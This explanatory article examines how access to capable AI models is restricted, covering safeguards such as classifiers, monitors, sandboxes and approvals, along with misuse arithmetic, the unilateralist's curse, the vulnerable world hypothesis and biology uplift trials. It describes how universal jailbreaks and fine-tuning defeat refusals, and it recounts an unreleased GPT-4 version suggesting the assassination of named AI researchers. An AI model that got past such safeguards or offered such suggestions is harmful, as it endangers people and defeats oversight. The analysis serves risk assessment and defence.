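# Why lightly restricted access to AI model outputs can lead to harm, and how access to capable models is decided

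## What is access to a model's outputs, and how can it be restricted?

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, usually a written request, into an output, such as an answer, an image, working code or one step in a longer task. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models and decide who may use them and on what terms. People disagree about those terms because the same abilities serve harmful and harmless purposes. Loose terms let a few malicious or careless people use a very capable tool, while strict terms hinder everyone else, including people who defend against attacks, and leave a lot of power with whoever sets them.

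A trained model consists of weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts to improve its outputs. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Someone who has access only to the outputs must send each request to a server that another party controls, and that party can decline to answer. Most ways of restricting use depend on this difference.

### From a request to an action

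The owner of a small online shop might paste the code of its login page into a chat window and ask whether it has a security flaw. The request goes to the AI developer's servers, where the model generates a reply that then appears on the owner's screen. The owner still has to judge the reply and rewrite the code. A thief with a copy of the same code could ask the same question and use the same reply to break in. Outputs like this are dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

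The developer can add safeguards, meaning anything that makes harmful use of a model less likely, at several points on this route. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the public safety document for a family of models released that July, describes the safeguards on a working product. OpenAI trains the models to refuse certain requests. During a conversation, a fast classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) checks whether the subject touches on cybersecurity or on biological and chemical risks. If it does, the text goes to a slower monitor, itself an AI model, which blocks high-risk replies. On the two more capable models, further classifiers read the model's internal activity and can pause a reply partway through while a separate check runs. OpenAI also looks for patterns across an account's conversations, and may restrict, suspend or ban the account.

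OpenAI reasons that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps. It says serious help with a cyberattack requires dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards) is of limited use if it works only once. If each of an attacker's tricks has a 90% chance of success, independent of the others, and a single failure ends the run, fifty in a row will succeed about once in 200 attempts. Real attackers can often retry, so their odds are better. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle because one way of prompting defeats the safeguards across many forbidden requests. OpenAI thinks some probably exist for any model, and tries to make them slow and expensive to find.

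How much a harmful reply matters also depends on what the person could have done without it. Uplift is how much a model raises someone's chance of completing a task, compared with the tools they had before. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed synthesis of research on AI risks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), researchers usually measure uplift by comparing how people perform a task with a model and how they perform it with a baseline, such as ordinary internet access.

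An agent shortens the path from output to action. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that its outputs become steps such as running code or sending messages. Suppose the shopkeeper asks an agent to find the flaw and repair it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, sets out what happens:

1. An application sends the model the request, together with a list of the tools available.
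2. The model produces a structured message that names a tool and supplies the details, for instance which file to edit and how.
3. Software outside the model carries out the operation and returns the result.
4. The model produces another tool request or a final answer, and the loop goes on until it stops.

Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own." A model can describe sending an email, but only a tool can send one. This may not reassure the shopkeeper much, since they might not read anything until the login page has already changed.

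Whoever runs a tool has an extra chance to intervene between the model proposing a step and the step being completed. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search, on its own servers, but it says the great majority of tool use involves tools that customers define and run themselves. Customers therefore largely set the limits on what those tools do.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the manual for its coding agent Codex, describes such limits. By default, Codex has no network access and can write only inside the current project folder, a confinement called a sandbox. To go beyond these limits, it needs approval from the user or, if the user prefers, from a second AI agent that reviews risky actions. A single setting removes both the sandbox and the approvals, so they mainly protect well-meaning users from the agent's mistakes and from hostile instructions planted in web pages,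 and do little against a user who means harm. The safeguards on the developer's servers still apply to that user, because each turn of the agent's loop sends a new request to the model.

Neither sandboxing an AI system nor having a person approve its decisions works for every task, even for well-meaning people. Bengio and colleagues note that a sandbox cannot confine an agent whose task is to act directly in the world, and that people who approve an AI system's decisions tend to trust it too much.

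### Four things a developer can restrict

A developer can control who uses a model, what the model will produce, what its outputs can do, and whether anyone can monitor its use and stop it. Words like "open" and "restricted" don't distinguish between these controls, though a developer can be strict about one and lax about another.

Restrictions on who may use a model include account requirements, age limits, regional blocks and checks on identity or purpose. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes their drawbacks: collecting personal data raises privacy concerns, a regional block shuts out everyone in the region, and terms of use are hard to enforce.

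Developers can limit what a model produces through refusals, filters or a narrower design. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) cites a Google image service whose face recognition worked only on a particular set of celebrities. Developers can sometimes choose between restricting the model and restricting its users. Shevlane observes that a developer that wanted to keep its model from being used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or could leave the model unchanged and turn away users who want it for diagnosis. The second option keeps the medical knowledge available to everyone else, but it works only as well as the developer's vetting of users.

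The effects of a model's outputs depend on the available tools and on the speed and volume of output. A million fraudulent emails sent in one morning can do much more harm than a single one. Developers therefore cap the number of requests an account can make in a given time. Solaiman and colleagues suggest that the cost of large or high-quality outputs can also discourage malicious users, while fast replies help them produce more.

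A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also record use, block an account or withdraw a feature that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects become apparent, they are already irreversible. If a developer can revoke access, it can still act on evidence that arrives late. However, recording use involves some surveillance of people who may be typing in private or commercially sensitive material.

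Common arrangements differ on all four:

| Arrangement | Who may use it | What it will produce | What outputs can do | Watching and cutting off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat window | Almost anyone | Whatever refusals and filters let through | Little until a person acts on them | Possible |
| Public interface for software, with tools | Almost anyone who opens an account | Whatever refusals and filters let through | Whatever the customer's tools allow, up to a cap on requests | Possible, though one account may serve many people |
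| Vetted access | People or organisations whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | More, within an agreed field | Often more, within agreed limits | Possible, with a known person or organisation to hold responsible |
| Downloaded weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anything the model is capable of, once the holder removes its refusals | Whatever the holder connects | Not possible on the holder's own machine |

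Access is lightly restricted when it is loose on all four at once: almost anyone can use the model, with little checking of identity or purpose; the limits on what it produces are weak; its outputs can drive tools quickly and in bulk; and either nobody monitors its use or nobody can cut the user off. This is a matter of degree, and a firm limit in one place can make up for a loose one elsewhere. Public availability alone does not make access lightly restricted. GPT-5.6 was open to the general public, but OpenAI monitored its use and reserved the most sensitive biological and cybersecurity help for vetted users.

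### The range of release options

Much of the debate about access has been about release, meaning which parts of a model a developer makes available. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Google's image generator Imagen was a publicly known example. In gradual or staged release, a developer opens a model up over time, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2. Hosted access means use through a website or app, as with the image generator Midjourney. Access through an application programming interface, or API, lets other companies' software send requests to the model, which is how OpenAI first offered GPT-3. A downloadable model has weights that people can copy. A fully open model also comes with its training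 data and code, as does BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built together.

More open access makes outside research and auditing easier and spreads power beyond a few rich companies, but it also makes risks harder to control. Solaiman treats this tension as central to any release decision.

Of the six levels, staged release describes how access changes over time, while the other five describe access at a given point. Whether to admit everyone or only selected users is a separate choice, which a developer can make for a hosted model, an API or a download. Solaiman points out that limiting access to selected users is least reliable for downloads, since approved users can pass the weights on.

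Bengio and colleagues give an updated version that leaves out staged release and splits API access into sending requests to a model and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. The split is useful because, according to Solaiman and colleagues, fine-tuning can override safety measures even when the model's weights stay private and the customer intends no harm. The updated version also separates open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from fully open ones. Most publicly released models are only open-weight and come without the training code or data.

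A model's place on this range determines some of the four restrictions but not others. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them. An API allows the developer to monitor use and revoke access, but a developer can also run an API without monitoring how it is used.

### Releasing a model and making it usable

Two years after the original range was published, Solaiman and colleagues argued that the debate had become too narrow, because posting a model's weights on a public website does not mean that many people can use them. They describe access along three axes: resourcing (the hardware and money needed), technical usability (whether people without special skills can operate the model) and utility (what users get out of it, such as whether it works in their language).

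The cost of hardware is the clearest limit on who can run an open-weight model. In early 2025, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight specialised chips to run in a compressed form. At about $25,000 each, these came to $200,000 before the cost of servers. DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, needed about $256,000 worth of chips, but a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) cost $1.10 through DeepSeek's own API. Anyone who cannot afford the chips has to rent them or go through a company that hosts the model, and that company can monitor requests and block users much as the developer of a closed model can.

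However, cost is a weak barrier. It hardly deters well-funded groups, and developers also produce small models that imitate large ones. Solaiman and colleagues mention a version of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model that runs on a personal computer.

For people with little technical skill, a model's ease of use can matter more than whether its weights are released. Chat windows made models useful to people with no technical background, including some who mean harm. Solaiman and colleagues point to apps that put a simple interface on image generators, which people, including minors, have used to make sexual images of others without their consent. Few of those users could have set up an image model from its raw weights. An unskilled person may find a closed model behind a free chat window far easier to misuse than an open-weight model with no interface, although the closed model's provider can monitor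 how people use it.

### Structured access

Shevlane uses the term "structured access" for letting people use a model through an interface that the developer controls, without giving them the model itself. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Structured access aims to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends the harm, and to prevent users from getting around the limits by altering the model or building their own copy.

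The other aims of restricting access depend on preventing people from copying or altering the model. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then publishes the weights, anyone with the skill can train the refusals away. To prevent this, the developer keeps the weights private and guards against their theft from its servers. It may also limit how many requests each user can make, because someone who collects enough outputs can train an imitation on them.

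Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Earlier thinking about risky research focused on the information and asked which parts to publish. That approach works tolerably for facts such as medical records, where some can be disclosed and others kept private, but badly for know-how, because no amount of disclosure lets people do only the good things. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose outputs were often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users then either could not run the chatbot or found substitute code online and had the complete chatbot.

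Structured access can in principle extend to models that run on the user's machine. Researchers have proposed protecting such models by encrypting the weights so that they work properly only with a secret key, or by making the model so sensitive that any change to the weights ruins its performance. Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle and prefers remote access unless the application rules it out, as with a self-driving car, which cannot count on a connection.

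One objection to restricting access is that it concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could make the decisions instead, and that handing out copies spreads power less than people assume. Everyone who receives a copy can use it as they like, but they gain no say over how others use theirs. A technology that everyone can get also doesn't necessarily help the weak most. Handcuffs are widely available but mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to make arrests. Similarly, employees with access to an AI surveillance system could not use it on their boss.

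The distinction between being free to use something and having a say over its use seems right. But it favours structured access only where the public has a say, which was not the case in Shevlane's own leading example, where OpenAI decided for itself which applications of GPT-3 to permit. Shevlane proposed handing those decisions to a neutral third party.

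## Why would wide access cause harm if most users mean well?

Wide access can cause harm even though almost everyone who uses an AI model wants help with something like homework, code or a difficult letter. A tiny share of a very large number of users can still be several people, and one person is enough to cause some kinds of damage. This is the argument for restricting access despite its drawbacks.

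### The argument in five premises

1. People can turn a model's outputs into acts that harm others.
2. Some users are malicious, reckless or mistaken.
3. The model raises the chance that these users succeed in doing something harmful.
4. The limits on use stop too few of them.
5. Society cannot absorb or reverse the damage.

If all five are true of some kind of harm, wide access will eventually lead to serious harm of that kind. They can be true of one kind and false of another. For example, a model might write convincing scam emails but be useless in a laboratory. Even when all five are true, the developer shouldn't necessarily restrict access, because the benefits of wide access could outweigh the harm.

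Some harms require little more than text or know-how, which a model can supply. Malicious code and fraudulent messages consist entirely of text, and an agent can carry out many of the steps of a cyberattack itself. There may also be physical harms for which the materials are easy to get and the know-how is scarce, so a clear explanation removes most of the difficulty. Model outputs help less when the materials are hard to get. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce even with good instructions.

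Few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, and those who do have rarely been good at it. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes groups that use violence to reach a goal, with whom governments can sometimes negotiate, from groups that want destruction for its own sake. The second kind are much smaller and therefore probably less competent. The post also notes that very bad attacks look feasible and some people would like to carry them out, yet such attacks have not happened. Either they are harder than they look, the people who want them are less able than we imagine, or existing defences work better than we think.

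The argument holds even if such people are rare, though. Bostrom thinks a randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, whether out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or a wish to see what would happen, so a large enough population will contain a few who do. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group Al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. Most attackers are incompetent, but that is not very reassuring if a model can make up for it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who describes most individual attackers as disturbed and unpredictable and suggests that the unskilled ones might gain the most from AI.

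A sceptic could argue that models don't make up for a lack of skill, because the dangerous information is already available through search engines and textbooks, skilled attackers don't need help, and unskilled ones can't follow it. Researchers can test this by measuring uplift, which is how much a model improves people's performance at a task. The results will differ between tasks and between models, so finding no uplift from an old chatbot is weak evidence about a new agent.

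Uplift may grow as models become more useful for ordinary work. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe a "bad principal problem": if the person an AI system obeys wants to misuse it, making the system more obedient makes it more dangerous. Their example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained first to be as helpful as possible and only then to be harmless. When a tester using the version in between pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version, but it shows that training a model to be helpful doesn't also make it restrained, and that developers have to add restraint separately.

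Imperfect safeguards can still be useful, because many people who would like help with a crime will give up if it takes them weeks to get it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) relies on this in setting out how a developer might argue that its safeguards are good enough. Testers measure how long a user would have to spend finding a way around the safeguards, and the developer then judges whether that much effort would put people off. But one person can find a way around them and share it with everyone else. Once somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, the next user may need only minutes to get past the safeguards, until the developer notices and fixes the flaw.

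A developer might also have too little reason to improve its safeguards. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to gain from deploying it but not safe enough for society to gain. This can happen because the developer collects the revenue while other people bear much of the harm.

Finally, societies absorb a lot of damage. Banks refund victims of fraud and software companies repair flaws after an attack, and both can use AI to do it faster. This is a strong reply for harms that are small or slow, but a much weaker one for deaths, which can't be undone, and for anything that spreads by itself before a defence is ready. In the essay that Axios quotes, Amodei worries most about biology, because it has such destructive potential and is so hard to defend against. Guest and colleagues suggest "hardening" society against misuse in advance,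 which would make the fifth premise less true if it were done before the attacks began.

### Putting numbers on the argument

A simple formula shows how the premises combine. Suppose that N people have access to a model, that a share p of them attempt some serious harm, and that each attempt has a chance q of succeeding. The chance that any particular user both tries and succeeds is p × q, so the expected number of successes is Npq. The chance that a particular user does not succeed is 1 − pq. If users act independently, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − pq)^N, and the chance of at least one success is therefore:

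1 − (1 − pq)^N

If a model has ten million users and one in a million attempts the harm, there will be about ten attackers. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true proportion for any serious harm.

| People with access | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million, using older tools | 0.001 | 0.01 | About 1% |
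| 10 million, using the model | 0.01 | 0.1 | About 9.5% |
| 10,000, using the model | 0.01 | 0.0001 | About 0.01% |
| 10,000, using the model, one of whom is an attacker | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% |

With the model, 99 out of 100 attempts still fail, but the chance that at least one of the ten attackers succeeds is more than nine times as high as without it. If these are yearly figures and nothing changes, the chance of at least one success within ten years is about 63%.

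Shrinking the group to 10,000 people removes less of the risk than the calculation suggests. The calculation shows nearly all of the risk disappearing because it assumes that attackers are as rare among the 10,000 as among the general public, but attackers have a special reason to seek access. If one of the ten attackers gets in, the chance of a successful attack from within the group goes back up to 1%.

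The attackers outside the group still have their older tools, which give them roughly a 1% chance of at least one success between them. So the restriction reduces the total risk from 9.5% to about 1%, or to about 1.9% if one attacker gets in. That is a large reduction, but much smaller than the table alone suggests. If the excluded attackers can download an equally capable model, the restriction hardly reduces the total risk.

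*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* counts only the risk that an AI assistant adds, so the developer isn't blamed for risks that would exist anyway. The developer first estimates the risk without its assistant, based on how long an attack takes and how willing novices are to spend that time. It then estimates the risk with the assistant available, including how far the safeguards reduce it, and subtracts the first estimate from the second.

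The formula also ignores the possibility that attempts may not be independent. Suppose ten attackers each have a 1% chance of success. If their chances are independent, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one succeeds and a 0.4% chance that two or more do. If they all depend on the same universal jailbreak, which has a 1% chance of working, there is a 99% chance that nobody succeeds and a 1% chance that all ten do. The expected number of successes is the same in both cases. The shared jailbreak makes at least one success less likely, but it could still be more dangerous, because ten simultaneous attacks could be far worse than ten spread over several years.

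This calculation also leaves out the size of the harm. If one in a thousand of the ten million users attempts fraud and a tenth of those attempts succeed, there will be a thousand frauds, which could easily do less damage in total than one engineered epidemic. A developer therefore has to multiply the number of successes by the damage each one does, and that damage is often harder to estimate than the chance of success.

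Wide access also has benefits, which grow with N as the harms do. Some reduce the risk directly, because defenders can use the same model. If their work halves the attackers' chance of success, from 0.01 to 0.005, the chance of at least one success drops from 9.5% to about 4.9%. If defenders' use of the model lowers q below the original 0.001, restricting access would increase the risk. This could happen in cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it. It is less likely in biology, where finding a weakness in the human body doesn't let anyone repair it.

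### When one mistaken judgement is enough

People can also cause serious harm while trying to do good. Suppose that twenty people are each able to publish a dangerous discovery. Publishing it would be a bad idea, but each of them has a 5% chance of thinking it's a good one. The chance that all twenty hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that somebody publishes. With a hundred people, that chance rises to over 99%.

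Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Even if nobody in the example is selfish or biased, the group acts too often because the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and the highest of many honest estimates tends to be too high. Winning bidders at auctions tend to overpay for the same reason. Armstrong (2016) also starts from auctions in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, noting that the winner may have paid more than every other participant thought the item was worth.

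In the mathematical version, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, so the action is moderately harmful. A person acting alone will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. The case of Joseph Rotblat is less clear. In 1939, Rotblat, a physicist, realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He at first decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he told colleagues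 because he feared a German bomb, and so set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether speaking up was a mistake.

A capable AI model can make this problem worse by increasing the number of people who can act. If only twenty laboratories can make a risky organism, only twenty judgements have to be right. If a model lets a thousand amateurs make it, and each has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. This assumes that their errors are independent, which may not be true if they all ask the same model for advice. That model could prevent most of the mistakes by explaining the danger well, or cause many at once by wrongly reassuring people.

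One objection, made in the LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, is that the curse doesn't afflict every agent, because sensible people can allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues agree that ideally rational agents could avoid it. To do so, each person should ask before acting what the action is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and decided against it. In one of their examples, the only person able to act should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

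But this requires people to know roughly how many others are in the same position. Members of a scientific committee know this, while someone using a public chatbot at home has no idea how many other users have had the same plan and dropped it.

Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They can do this by sharing information, adjusting their own beliefs, or leaving the decision to someone else. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out that even a silly rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias. They prefer deferring to existing laws and institutions. Their example is a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for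 information that could be misused, after two published studies that some people thought could help with biological weapons.

Conformity also has dangers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action, and notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If twenty bodies could each veto the release of a useful model, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there would be a 64% chance that at least one blocked it. Bostrom and colleagues accept this, and count the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as a possible real example. So the curse is a reason to make some decisions collectively, but not to let anyone who is worried stop everyone else.

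### Small acts that add up

Some harms come from acts that would be harmless if only a few people did them. Suppose a volunteer maintains free software, and users who want to help ask a model to look for bugs in it and send the volunteer what it finds. If each mistaken report wastes perhaps ten minutes of the volunteer's time, a thousand of them waste about 167 hours, more than four weeks of full-time work.

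Bostrom describes a much larger version of this problem, in which many people have an incentive to do something slightly damaging and the combined effect devastates civilisation. His model is climate change, where emissions from cars wouldn't matter if only a small fraction of the people able to drive did so. Terrorism requires very unusual motives, but this kind of harm can come from wanting convenience and money, as almost everyone does.

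This difference matters for access because the usual safeguards are designed to catch unusual people and unusual requests. A monitor that reads the bug-hunting conversations one at a time won't flag any of them. Checking users' identities and purposes won't help either, since they would all pass. Caps on volume, higher prices and rules set by the recipients have a better chance of working.

In most such cases the damage builds up gradually, so people can see it coming and adapt. The volunteer, for example, could demand proof that a bug is real, or use another model to sort the reports. Bostrom had to imagine a temperature rise of 15 or 20 degrees, instead of about 3, to make climate change a threat to civilisation. The harm from small acts is a good reason to limit volume, but it doesn't seem to justify keeping a model from the public altogether.

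### Acting on answers that nobody can check

The shopkeeper who asked an agent to repair a login page can see whether customers can still log in, but can't read code and so can't tell whether the repair left a new security hole. If it did, much of the harm will fall on the customers whose passwords leak. The shopkeeper isn't malicious or even especially careless. People often use models for work they can't do themselves, and they usually can't check that work either.

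In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined whether a very intelligent AI could be made safe by allowing it only to answer questions. They concluded that such a system, which they called an Oracle AI, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. An AI that only answers questions still affects the world, because people act on its answers. Having a person decide whether to act on an answer is a safeguard only if that person can recognise a bad one.

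In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) apply similar reasoning to a language model that only predicts how a document would continue from its opening. A careful team could use a powerful model like this to predict what good safety researchers would write, and then use the research. But if someone asks for a document from the distant future, the model might predict text by a hostile superintelligent AI, written to manipulate its readers. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a member of the careful team asking about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or checking what stock prices will be when they retire, and accidentally coming across manipulative text.

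This scenario is speculative because it requires a model far better at prediction than those of 2023 and assumes that prediction is a good description of what the model does. The same paper makes a more ordinary point that seems harder to dispute. Training a powerful model is expensive, but trying out a new request is cheap, so one group's careful habits don't carry over to the next group that gets a similar model. Safe use by the developer's own staff is therefore weak evidence about what will happen once millions of people have the model.

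People have always relied on experts they can't check, such as doctors and mechanics, but doctors need licences and patients can sue them. Experts' mistakes are also mostly separate, so a bad mechanic harms the customers of only one garage. A popular AI model with a hidden flaw, however, can give the same bad advice to everyone who asks. The developer can correct the flaw for everyone at once if it still controls the model and somebody notices the problem.

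Safety work can make people less likely to notice harm. Guest and colleagues warn that some efforts to make AI systems safer may create a false sense of security and lead people to skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. They recommend outside audits and want developers to remain able to change or withdraw a system after release.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In the extreme version of the premise that society can't absorb the damage, a single technology could destroy civilisation. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it couldn't uninvent the technology if it did.

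Bostrom imagines a different history of nuclear physics to show what a black ball might be like. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose he had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could ban research in nuclear physics, but somebody would leak the secret or rediscover it. They could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Hundreds of people would probably be willing to destroy a city, so hundreds of cities might be lost, even though no single person could destroy civilisation.

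The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make it extremely likely that civilisation will suffer devastation, unless the world moves far enough away from its present "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone strongly opposes.
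- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where states' vital security interests are involved.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global economic output lasting over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

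The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still count as a black ball. Suppose that five semi-skilled people need a year of work to use it. If the result is one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the result is a germ that could kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years, even if the number of attackers and their chance of success were the same.

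Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, very effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. The first two look unpromising as general solutions. The other two could require constant surveillance of everyone in the world, at least if the black ball were a biological weapon that was easy to make. Bostrom also lists milder measures that would protect against some black balls. One, a form of structured access, is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it.

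Critics doubt both that the danger is growing and that the remedies would help. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson says that many people in technology believe small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage, but that nobody has produced a data series showing it. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who says a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the papers on the unilateralist's curse, compared weapons by theoretical lethality. The deadliest weapons had become far deadlier over time, but an AK-47 rifle was about as lethal per dollar as a nuclear bomb, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

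This is good evidence against the idea that technology automatically gives individuals more destructive power. It is less reassuring about AI, because the lack of a support team has been one of the main obstacles for individuals, and an AI agent is meant to do work that used to take other people. Whether it can do enough of that work is again a question about uplift.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Very unlikely disasters can be used to argue for more government, but equally unlikely ones, such as a permanent world tyranny, can be used to argue for less, and it's hard to weigh them against each other. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* raises a similar concern about surveillance. Even if used well, surveillance would discourage free thought and unusual behaviour, and people might neglect other defences because they trusted it. A totalitarian government could use it to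 stay in power indefinitely, and malicious people would have a strong reason to seek jobs in the surveillance system.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks the urn is a misleading comparison because it makes invention look random. Researchers could instead map possible technologies in advance and avoid the dangerous ones. Ćirković also points out that oppression can add people to the apocalyptic residual, like Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel can't show how common this is, but if it happens at all often, intrusive policing could increase the number of people who want to attack even as it reduces each attacker's chance of success.

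Some critics attack a stronger claim than the one Bostrom made. According to a comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, another critique of the hypothesis, Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a biological technology exists that could kill billions in one malicious use. The comment also quotes his view that the case for surveillance and global governance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Checking who may use an AI model for certain kinds of laboratory work is a much smaller imposition than watching everyone all the time, so a much less certain danger can justify it.

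## How much do model outputs help someone attempt harm?

Experiments can measure one quantity in the argument for restricting access, the chance that an attempt at harm succeeds, which is q in the formula Npq. In biology, researchers found that the models of mid-2025 made novices much better at answering hard questions but improved their laboratory work only modestly, if at all. In cybersecurity, two of OpenAI's models broke into a well-defended simulated company network in late 2026 without human help. None of these experiments involved a real attacker or victim, so estimating q from their success rates requires several further assumptions.

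### Novices at the laboratory bench

The largest trial of hands-on work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models.

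The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond the goal of each task. Those with AI access could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

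The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The trial could also have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues designed it on the assumption that about 19% of people would succeed without models and 40% with them, but only nine people succeeded in total. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but weak evidence that the models made no difference.

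Some results suggested a smaller benefit. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to trust it less than the main result.

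If everything else stayed the same, raising q by a factor of 1.4 would cause 40% more successful attacks on average. But the 5% success rate is not an estimate of q. The participants' job was easier than an attacker's in some ways, because they didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, keep their work secret or combine the separate tasks into one project. An attacker, however, could work for longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

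### Novices answering questions on a computer

Novices gained much more from models when they only had to answer questions or write code. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of problems relevant to biological weapons. Some were multiple-choice questions about handling viruses, while others were programming problems that could take up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a science background alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each, either with models or without them.

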